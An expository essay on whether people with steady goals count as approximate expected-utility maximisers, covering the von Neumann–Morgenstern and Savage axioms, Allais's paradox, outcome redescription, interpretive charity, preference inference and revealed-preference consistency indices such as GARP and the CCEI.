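# Do People with Consistent Goals Count as Approximate Expected-Utility Maximisers?

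## What is an expected-utility maximiser, and how do real people fall short of one?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Each option may lead to various outcomes, each with its own probability. The person choosing gives each outcome a number, called its utility, that represents how much they want it. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

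Philosophers mostly treat expected-utility theory as a standard for how people ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, classical economists often use it to describe how people do choose. No one fits that description exactly, so anyone who uses the theory this way relies on some idea of "near enough".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that the traveller would find exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok gets 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would give up Bangkok for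 an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam (0.80 against 0.75), but would keep Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff were 60%.

The zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and no choice changes. The relative distances between the utilities do affect choices, so a ranking of the three cities is not enough. The same ranking would allow Bangkok a utility of 0.1 or 0.9 on the original scale, and an expected-utility maximiser would accept the 60% gamble at one of those values and refuse it at the other.

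### The axioms and the theorem

The holiday example assumed that the traveller judges gambles by their averages. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for this assumption in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities, and showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if by comparing averages. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, takes the now common version of these conditions from the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage. It has three axioms.

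*Ordering* requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that someone who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r. Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether everyone must be able to rank a world in which two more people learn to read against one in which two more people reach the age of sixty.

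*Continuity* requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else.

*Independence* requires that if someone prefers lottery p to lottery q, they also prefer a mixture of p and any third lottery to a mixture of q and that same lottery in the same proportion. In a mixture, chance decides which of the two lotteries the person plays. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three prizes, in which a 60% chance of playing the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a 40% chance of playing (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) are equivalent to the single lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

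The economist Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom with a coin-toss argument, which *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) reconstructs. Suppose heads brings p or q, depending on your choice, and tails brings s whatever you chose. Your choice makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, so you should choose as you would between p and q alone. The theory relies on independence more than on any other axiom, and most of the dispute about the theory concerns it. Yet Mongin points out that the 1947 appendix did not contain it as a separate condition, and that other writers drew it out over the following years.

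A person's preferences obey the three axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Results of this kind are called representation theorems, and this one is very secure, since the program Lean checked Li's proof of it step by step. The theorem derives the utilities from the person's preferences, and it doesn't establish whether anyone has such numbers in mind.

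### Beliefs, and what happens when they change

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but few decisions outside a casino do. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) removed the need for given probabilities. Savage described a decision in terms of acts, states of the world and outcomes. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, the acts are living on a boat and staying in one's home town, and the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, such as life on a storm-damaged boat.

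Savage placed axioms on preferences between acts and derived from them both a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state. For example, someone who would rather win £100 if the boat is seaworthy than win £100 if a fair coin lands heads is treating the probability that the boat is seaworthy as greater than one half, even if they never think of a number. In place of independence, Savage used a "sure-thing principle", under which a state where two acts lead to the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. The two conditions are so similar that participants in the early debates conflated them, though Mongin stresses that they are not mathematically equivalent.

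Both theorems concern preferences at a single moment, while Bayes' rule covers how probabilities should change when a person learns something new. The new probability of a hypothesis should be the old probability that the hypothesis and the evidence were both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Suppose the would-be sailor is 80% confident that the boat is sound, and a surveyor passes 90% of sound boats and 30% of unsound ones. Before the survey, the probability that the boat was sound and would pass was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that it was unsound and would pass was 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the boat passes, the sailor's confidence should rise to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%.

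A Bayesian expected-utility maximiser is an agent who has coherent probabilities, updates them by this rule, and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

### A pair of choices that no utility function fits

The best-known evidence that people are not maximisers comes from pairs of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave a simple version to 95 people. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. The participants made hypothetical choices anonymously and were told that there was no correct answer.

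| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| | 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing | 20% |
| Second choice | 25% chance of 3,000, otherwise nothing | 35% |
| | 20% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing | 65% |

Most people took the smaller prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0, which the free zero point allows. Then the two majority answers imply:

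- First choice: u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000).
- Second choice: 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and therefore, multiplying by four, 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

These two choices contradict each other whatever utilities a person assigns to the money, so caution about risk cannot explain them. A person who cares only about average winnings prefers the gamble on 4,000 both times (3,200 against 3,000, then 800 against 750). A cautious person whose utility is the square root of the money prefers 3,000 both times (54.8 against 50.6, then 13.7 against 12.6). Both of these people maximise expected utility, but someone who switches between 3,000 and 4,000 does not.

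The percentages in the table imply only that at least 45% of respondents gave this particular pair of answers. Kahneman and Tversky report that over half violated the theory, a figure that includes anyone who switched the other way.

These choices seem to violate independence, since the second choice amounts to a one-in-four chance of facing the first. This conclusion also assumes that people see a 20% chance of 4,000 as the same thing as a 25% chance of an 80% chance of 4,000. Mongin calls this assumption the principle of compound lotteries and observes that the experiments cannot, by logic alone, show which of the two principles people violated. The algebra is the same in either case.

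The effect also occurs with prizes other than money. Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people about holidays, and 78% preferred a guaranteed week in England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were cut to 10% for the week and 5% for the tour, 67% preferred the tour. The effect also occurs when neither option is certain. In another group of 66 people, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but when the chances were cut to 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% preferred the chance of 6,000.

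### Calculating, and behaving as if one calculated

Long before these experiments, Friedman and Savage had answered a cruder objection, that nobody consults a utility curve before buying insurance. In their 1948 reply, which Starmer quotes at length, they hypothesised that people behave as if they compared expected utilities and knew the odds. They did not claim that people actually calculate, and the only test they accepted was whether the hypothesis gave "a sufficiently good approximation to reality for the purpose at hand". Their example was an expert billiard player, whose shots one can predict by supposing that he works out the angles from the laws of mechanics. He doesn't do these calculations, but his shots go roughly where the formulas would send them, which is why people call him an expert.

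The claim that people actually compute expected utilities is much stronger, and neither theorem supports it. A reader commenting on the online entry *Expected utility agent* warns against inferring that an agent "is" a maximiser from the fact that it "can be viewed as" one, since that may be possible even if nothing inside the agent resembles a utility function.

Stopping to calculate can even lower expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a problem about someone who can turn left, turn right, or stop to compute which turn is better and then take it. If computing takes time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than stopping to compute, though the person may not know which. Habits, plans and rules of thumb often lead people to the better turn with little effort, so a person who relies on them may maximise expected utility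 very well.

The "as if" reading is only about what people choose, so discoveries about how they think don't count against it. The switch between Allais's two choices does, because the theory predicts that people won't switch. The comparison with the billiard player doesn't explain this failure, since it shows only that people can choose as the theory predicts without doing the calculations in their heads.

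### Steady aims and imperfect choices

People also fall short outside choices between lotteries. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader already accepts, so a person with coherent probabilities would be confident of it at once. Chess is a larger example. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that either one side has a winning strategy or both can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesian agents who cared only about winning would therefore agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. People also have simpler lapses, such as going to the shop for soap and coming home without it.

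The forgetful shopper still wanted soap, and the chess player wants to win throughout the game. Each is a non-ideal agent with consistent goals, meaning a person whose aims are stable over time but whose beliefs, calculations and choices contain errors.

The axioms don't require a person's goals to stay the same over time. Someone can want money all their life and still violate independence across Allais's two choices, because independence concerns how preferences between gambles fit together. A person could also satisfy every axiom on Monday and want something quite different on Tuesday. Believing in the axioms doesn't guarantee obeying them either. Starmer recounts that Savage himself violated independence when he first met Allais's problem and then called his answer an error, though others dispute that it was one.

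A person could count as an approximate expected-utility maximiser in three senses. They could nearly obey the axioms, and economists have devised scores that measure how nearly. They could mostly make the same choices as an ideal maximiser with the same goal. Or they could have a small payoff loss, which is the expected utility they give up, judged by their own goal, compared with the best available choice. A person can be close to the ideal in one of these senses while being far from it in another.

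Someone who wants only to win as much money as possible on average, but gives the usual answers to Allais's two choices, clearly violates independence and gets one of the two choices wrong. Their answers still win 3,800 on average (3,000 from the first choice and 800 from the second), which is 95% of the maximum average of 4,000.

A chess player can find the best move thirty-nine times out of forty and still lose the game by leaving the queen where the opponent can take it on the fortieth. The player's choices match the ideal ones 97.5% of the time, but the payoff is the same as for any other lost game.

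A person can satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and still lose money on average. Imagine a gambler who is 90% sure that a fair coin will land heads, and who accepts a bet that pays £4 on heads and costs £6 on tails. By her own probabilities the bet is worth £3, so she is right to take it, and her preferences may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. But because the coin is fair, she loses an average of £1 per toss.

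## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising expected utility?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility if there are no limits on what counts as an outcome. We can assign a utility of 1 to an agent's doing whatever it in fact does and 0 to its doing anything else. Its actions then always have the highest expected utility available, so it is a perfect maximiser. If maximising meant only this, every agent would be a perfect maximiser and none could be merely an approximate one.

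This works even for people who gave the usual answers to Allais's two choices. No utilities for 3,000 and 4,000 pounds fit those answers, but utilities can fit them if an outcome includes the option that led to it as well as the sum of money. In the first choice, the certain 3,000 gets a utility of 1, and any result of gambling gets 0. In the second, any result of taking the 20% chance of 4,000 gets 1, and any result of taking the 25% chance of 3,000 gets 0. In both choices, the usual answer then has an expected utility of 1 and the alternative has 0. The contradiction disappears because the two choices no longer have any outcome in common.

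### Paying to go round in a circle

The same method removes violations of transitivity. A traveller with a ticket to Paris pays £30 to swap it for a ticket to Brussels, £30 to swap that for a ticket to Cologne, and £30 to swap that for a ticket to Paris. She ends up with the ticket she started with and £90 less. If the outcomes are destinations, no assignment of utilities fits her choices, because Brussels would need a higher utility than Paris, Cologne a higher utility than Brussels, and Paris a higher utility than Cologne.

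If each outcome also includes the number of swaps she has made, we can assign a utility of 0 to Paris with no swaps, 1 to Brussels after one swap, 2 to Cologne after two, and 3 to Paris after three. The two Paris outcomes are now different, so there is no cycle. She could keep paying to swap for ever and still be maximising expected utility.

Descriptions of this kind are sometimes correct, even though they look like cheating. A second traveller pays £30 for each of three trains, from Paris to Brussels, on to Cologne and back to Paris. She also ends where she started with £90 less, but she has had a holiday. She cares about what happened on the way, so it belongs in the description of her outcomes. Both travellers make the same payments, so the payments don't show which of them cares about the route.

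### Shah's version and a reply to it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the argument in a general form in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), where he disputes the idea that a highly intelligent AI system must have goals. An agent's policy is a rule that fixes what it will do after every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets a utility of 1 at every step, and any other policy would get less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", though neither seems to want anything.

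Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still true, and it is useful to someone who already has probabilities and a ranking of outcomes and wants to know how to choose between gambles. But most of its axioms concern lotteries, and in Shah's construction an agent brings about one history when it could have brought about others, without any lotteries. Without uncertainty, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and an observer can always produce one by placing the history that happened above the others. A comment on *Expected utility agent* makes the same point, that such theorems have no content where there is no uncertainty.

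In the discussion of Shah's post, a reader objected that nobody had meant "outcome" in this sense. People who say that an agent maximises utility are usually thinking of states of the world, such as who owns what at a given time. If only states have utilities, being in Paris has the same utility however the traveller got there, and her cycle really is inconsistent. Shah agreed that people intended this, but objected that the restriction comes from intuition and not from the theorem. He also doubted that it was enough, since a sufficiently detailed state of the world could distinguish almost anything. The states would have to be coarse and include only features that people care about.

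Restricting outcomes to states can also exclude too much. The second traveller's holiday would count as a pure loss if the only outcomes were her location and her bank balance. The claim that someone maximises expected utility therefore depends on a judgement about which differences matter to them.

### Which differences between outcomes count?

The philosopher John Broome tried to say which differences should count. His main example is a man called Maurice, a case that Mamou (2018) examines at length in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he turned down mountaineering, but not if he turned down Rome. So staying at home is two different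 options for him, and his ranking no longer forms a cycle: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

Maurice's story is believable, but if people may split an outcome in two whenever their preferences clash, no preferences would violate transitivity. Broome called this the emptiness problem and offered two remedies. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction, but to require indifference between outcomes unless something about them justifies a preference. If fear of looking cowardly is not a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another, Maurice's preferences are irrational under either remedy, because the first counts staying at home as a single outcome and the second counts it as two but requires him to value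 them equally.

Both remedies conflict with the view, which goes back to David Hume, that a preference can be irrational only if it is inconsistent with other preferences. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that a follower of Hume must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences". Practical preferences are those between things a person could actually be offered.

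Broome's remedies give transitivity some content, but they are stricter than necessary for deciding whether someone has consistent goals. A collector who pays extra for banknotes with palindromic serial numbers may have no good reason to want them, but she may want them steadily all her life. Her purchases would look erratic to an economist who ignored the serial numbers. A test for consistent goals should therefore count any difference she cares about, even if she has no good reason to care about it.

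Another philosopher, James Dreier, suggested a test closer to this. Maurice's preferences are acceptable if he prefers mountaineering to home because of how the two compare, but not if he simply hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle. To find out, Dreier would ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative to home was Rome. Nobody could face this choice, but Maurice can say how he feels about it. Mamou replies with the example of a woman who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She likes skiing more than staying at home and Rome more than skiing, but in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test, but her choices make as much sense as Maurice's.

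Mamou thinks decision theory can't settle the matter. Anyone who sets out a decision problem implicitly claims to have included everything the decision-maker cares about. The axioms then show whether the preferences are consistent under that description, and Maurice can't switch descriptions whenever it suits him. Choosing the right description is a separate task, which Mamou thinks needs its own theory.

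Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, show that a new description of the options may remove an inconsistency simply by making inconsistency impossible. They discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes the middle slice when there are three slices of cake, and the smaller slice when only the smaller two are on offer. No fixed ranking of slices can explain this, because removing a slice she didn't take has changed her choice between the other two. She is polite and never takes the largest. The inconsistency disappears if the slices are redescribed as "largest" or "next to largest", with the other sizes on offer included in each description. But the two sets of slices then have no option in common, so no choices from them could be inconsistent.

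Baccelli and Mongin are harsher about Allais's choices. One could say that winning nothing is worse for a person who has turned down a certain prize, because they will regret turning it down. When Baccelli and Mongin developed this idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they could preserve the independence axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the rule of maximising expected utility and put constraints on the utility function, though he concedes that this may be impractical for regret.

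### Fixing the goal in advance

If the host knows about the polite guest's manners before the cake arrives, the host can predict that she will take the second-largest of four slices, and the largest when she is alone in her kitchen. Either prediction could be wrong, which makes her behaviour easier to assess. The 1-and-0 utility function gives no such predictions, because nobody can write it down until they know what she will do.

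Evidence of a person's goal can come from their plans, their statements, their earlier choices, or the rules of a game they have agreed to play. The more the experimenter assumes about the goal, the stricter the test. Suppose a cautious person takes the safer option in both of Allais's choices. They pass if the experimenter leaves open how much each sum of money is worth to them, but fail if the experimenter assumes that they want the highest average winnings.

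People's statements about their goals can be insincere or mistaken, and they need interpreting like other behaviour. If the first traveller says she loves swapping tickets, an observer has to decide what she means and whether to believe her.

### Charity

Philosophers call the task of working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch "radical interpretation". Donald Davidson and David Lewis both wrote about it, and Lewis's 1974 paper on the subject began as a response to Davidson, according to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*.

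Lewis later argued that an interpretation can fit everything a person does and still be absurd. In his simplified picture, an interpretation gives every possible world a probability and a value. It fits if, whatever evidence the person receives, they then do something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative. If an interpreter swaps the probabilities and values of two worlds in which the person sees the same things and acts in the same way, none of the expected values that matter for the person's behaviour change. By repeating such swaps, the interpreter could reinterpret a woman who loves her garden as one who longs for terrible things to happen in places she will never see, and her behaviour would fit both interpretations equally well.

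Interpreters therefore also need a principle that philosophers call charity, under which they should presume that a person has the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. These may include mistaken beliefs if the person's evidence was misleading. Lewis also thought that interpreters should favour natural categories over contrived ones. For example, most people want a long life. It would be perverse to say that they want one only if they were born between Tuesday and Sunday, and that anyone born on a Monday wants to live for an even number of weeks. Williams (2005) argues that favouring natural categories is a severely limited defence against deviant interpretations.

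The principle of charity rules out giving a person a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else, since nothing in a normal life would make it reasonable to want exactly the movements one happens to make. If Lewis was right that decision theory is just everyday psychology in formal language, the theory included this restriction from the start. Mongin (2018) compares Savage's theory with everyday psychology and rejects Lewis's view as too simple.

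If an interpreter picks the goal that makes a person's choices look most sensible, it is circular to then cite those choices as evidence that the person is sensible. A charitable reading can help identify the goal, but the interpreter needs new choices to judge how well the person pursues it.

### Descriptions that compress and predict

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a test that doesn't depend on what it is reasonable to want. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, a person can instead send that rule and a list of any dots that break it. This message is much shorter than 900 bits when there are few exceptions,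 but the saving shrinks as the exceptions increase, and eventually there is none.

In the same way, "she is trying to win" is a short description that accounts for many of a chess player's moves. Dennett says that thinking about an opponent this way can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves. The 1-and-0 function rules out none until the player's whole policy is specified, and it is no shorter to write down than that policy.

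Dennett's test suits the idea of approximate maximising because a description can pass it despite exceptions. An observer can describe a player as trying to win, allow for some blunders, and still make money by betting on her moves. The description fails if blunders become so common that the observer can no longer make money this way.

However, a short description of behaviour need not mention a goal. "It picks the action beginning with A" summarises Shah's agent well. To show that someone has a goal, we have to show that assuming the goal predicts their behaviour better than assuming an equally simple habit, especially when circumstances change. For example, if the bridge on their usual route is shut, a commuter who wants to get to work will find another route, while one who is only following a habit will make the usual left turn towards the bridge.

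More than one goal may pass the test. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well and dismiss their few failures as noise, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that even her suicide might not show that Brown had the better account, because Jones may predict better elsewhere, and that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this understates the disagreement, since Brown and Jones make different predictions. Engel (1995) objects in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes.

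### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

The hardest problem in working out a person's goals is that people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

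Even then, every possible reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into exactly these actions. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces this behaviour is enough to prove this.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of difficulty by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and the planner. Three useless explanations do very well on this measure:

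- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the 1-and-0 function again.
- The person wants *not* to do what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

No explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because it must contain enough information to reconstruct it. These three add only a few lines of program to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a person would have to contain more, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, but do not prove,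 that sensible accounts are more complex than the useless ones. Their proofs about the useless explanations assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

A fourth explanation causes trouble even if the conjecture is wrong. The best account of a chess champion is that she wants to win and chooses her moves well. If we reverse both halves, she wants to lose and chooses the moves that serve that goal worst. Both accounts produce exactly the same moves, and the second needs a program only a couple of minus signs longer. A preference for simplicity can't tell us which account is right, and neither can Dennett's test, because the two accounts compress her games equally well and make the same predictions.

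Nobody believes the second account. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how badly they are likely to err. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

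If Alice were a computer program, we could look for her goals in the code. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. Human brains have no labelled parts to inspect in this way, and even in a program the inference relies on the parts representing what their labels suggest.

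If Alice is human, we would wait for a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. If she then folded cards that were certain to win, most people would conclude that she wanted him to win. They would be assuming that nobody plays poker badly enough to do that by mistake. That is a normative assumption, though a very safe one.

### What "consistent goals" has to mean

The claim that a person has consistent goals can be false only if there are limits on how it can be defended. Whoever makes the claim must define the outcomes before looking at the choices, and define them broadly enough that the same outcome can appear in more than one choice. The evidence for the goals must come from something other than the choices being tested. The claim must also limit the errors it allows. A modest limit is enough, such as assuming that people serve their own goals better when a problem is easy than when it is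 hard, and that they correct a mistake once they understand it.

Suppose a woman says she wants to pay off her mortgage as early as possible, and for years she has given up holidays to make extra payments. The outcomes are the dates on which she might finish paying. If she overlooks a cheaper loan but switches as soon as a friend shows her the figures, her goal was steady and she made a mistake. If she understands the figures and still keeps refusing to switch, though switching is free, then either she also wants something else or her goals are not consistent. Her friend may suggest that she hates filling in forms. That is a fair defence if it predicts something new about her, such as that she has left a tax refund unclaimed.

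## How is a person's distance from expected utility measured?

To test whether people's choices are consistent, economists often let them buy chances of winning money, which fixes the outcomes in advance. Suppose an experimenter sells two kinds of ticket before tossing a fair coin. A heads ticket pays £1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays £1 if it lands tails. Heads tickets cost 1 point each and tails tickets cost 2. The buyer has 12 points, which will be worthless afterwards, and she can buy fractions of a ticket. She buys 2 heads tickets and 5 tails tickets, written (2, 5).

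Her choice looks like a mistake, because the mirror-image bundle (5, 2) offers the same lottery, an even chance of £2 or £5, for only 9 points. With all 12 points she could have bought (6, 3), which offers an even chance of £3 or £6. Yet she gets a perfect score on the most widely used measure of consistency.

### Preferences revealed by purchases

The buyer's budget set contains every bundle that costs 12 points or less. Her choice of (2, 5) shows that she likes it at least as much as anything else in the set. If a rejected bundle was cheaper, she likes (2, 5) strictly more, because otherwise she would have done better by buying the cheaper bundle and spending the change on a little more of everything.

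Two purchases can reveal contradictory preferences. Suppose the experimenter swaps the prices, so that heads tickets cost 2 points and tails tickets cost 1, and the buyer now chooses (5, 2). She again spends 12 points, when (2, 5) would have cost only 9. Her first purchase revealed a strict preference for (2, 5) over (5, 2), and her second revealed the opposite.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, however long the chain of comparisons. If someone's purchases reveal that A is at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and so on down to bundle Z, then no purchase may reveal that Z is strictly better than A. The buyer's two purchases together violate GARP, but the first alone does not, because a single purchase from a budget of this kind cannot contradict itself.

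In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on such data. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that the result needs some assumption about the utility function, since a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. It is enough to assume that, whatever bundle she has, she would prefer some slightly different one. Purchases then satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function of this kind makes each of them the best she could afford.

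The proof turns GARP into arithmetic. Give each purchase *t* a utility *u(t)* and a positive number *λ(t)*, which is roughly the extra utility that one more point would have brought. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

*u(s)* ≤ *u(t)* + *λ(t)* × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − amount spent at *t*).

For the buyer's two purchases, this gives *u(2)* ≤ *u(1)* − 3*λ(1)* and *u(1)* ≤ *u(2)* − 3*λ(2)*. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ(1)* + *λ(2)*), which is impossible when both *λ*s are positive. Whenever such numbers exist, they yield a utility function. The utility of any bundle is the smallest value we get by putting it in place of *s* on the right-hand side of the general inequality for each purchase *t*.

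The first purchase on its own is easy to fit with a utility function. If the buyer values a tails ticket twice as much as a heads ticket, all bundles that cost 12 points are equally good to her, including (2, 5). That valuation would be reasonable if the goods were butter and bread. But the goods are pounds that she receives with equal probability, and Afriat's theorem doesn't use that fact.

### Disregarding part of the budget

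People who make dozens of purchases almost always violate GARP at least once, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly they violate it, the critical cost-efficiency index (CCEI). For a given fraction *e*, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than *e* times what the person spent. Lowering *e* therefore leaves fewer revealed preferences. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which no violations remain (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

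In the example, each rejected bundle cost 9 points out of 12. If *e* is above 0.75, both purchases still reveal strict preferences and the contradiction remains. At 0.75, each rejected bundle costs exactly the permitted amount, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. The index is therefore 0.75, which means disregarding a quarter of the budget.

Empirical papers often describe a score like this as "wasting" a quarter of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means spending more than necessary for the same benefit, and that no utility function fits an inconsistent person's choices, so there is no obvious benefit to hold fixed. One could hold the bundles fixed instead. If the buyer had bought each bundle at the other's prices, she would have spent 18 points instead of 24, and this 25% saving happens to match her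 score. But Echenique gives another pair of purchases with a score of 0.8, which would imply 20% waste, where the same swap saves 35%.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by interpreting it more carefully. A score of 0.75 means that, for some utility function, the person could never have saved much more than 25% on any purchase without becoming worse off. It also means that, for every well-behaved utility function, she could have saved almost 25% on at least one purchase. Echenique recommends this wording. On this reading, the index depends on the worst purchase, not the average one, so one careless choice can lower the score of someone who chose well dozens of times.

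Other measures use more of the data. The economist Hal Varian proposed shrinking each budget by a different amount and adding up the squares of the reductions. Houtman and Maks proposed counting the fewest choices one must discard to make the rest consistent, which for the buyer is one of her two purchases. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency? (2025)* describes a minimum cost index, which finds the set of revealed preferences with the lowest total value that can be deleted to restore consistency. For the buyer, that is one preference worth 3 points out of total spending of 24, or 12.5%. A money-pump index measures how much a trader could extract from a person by exploiting their contradictions.

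An example from Echenique shows how far these measures can diverge. Alice and Bob each make ten purchases of two goods, at prices that alternate between two levels. Each has two conflicting tastes, one for spending 90% of the budget on the first good and one for spending 90% on the second. Alice follows the same taste nine times out of ten, while Bob switches every time. Both score 0.8 on the efficiency index, and their scores on Varian's measure are close, at 0.16 for Alice and 0.20 for Bob. But only one of Alice's purchases has to be discarded to make the rest consistent, compared with five of Bob's.

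Counting discarded choices has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how serious each contradiction is. Suppose the two kinds of ticket had cost 1 point and 1.01 points, and the buyer had still spent most of her money on the more expensive kind both times. Her efficiency index would be 0.996, but she would still have to discard half her purchases.

### An efficiency index for expected utility

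None of these measures tests expected utility unless we also require the utility function to have the expected-utility form. For a bundle that pays *h* if a fair coin lands heads and *t* if it lands tails, that form is ½*u(h)* + ½*u(t)*, where *u* is the utility of money and rises with the amount.

The chosen bundle must be at least as good as every other bundle in the budget set, and there are infinitely many of them. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, proved that checking a finite grid is enough. The grid contains every bundle that can be made from zero and the payoffs the person chose. For the purchase of (2, 5), those payoffs are 0, 2 and 5, so the grid has nine bundles. One of them is (5, 2), which cost less than she spent, so (2, 5) would need to have a strictly higher expected utility. But both bundles have an expected utility of ½*u(2)*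 + ½*u(5)*, so this single purchase fails the test, whatever her attitude to risk.

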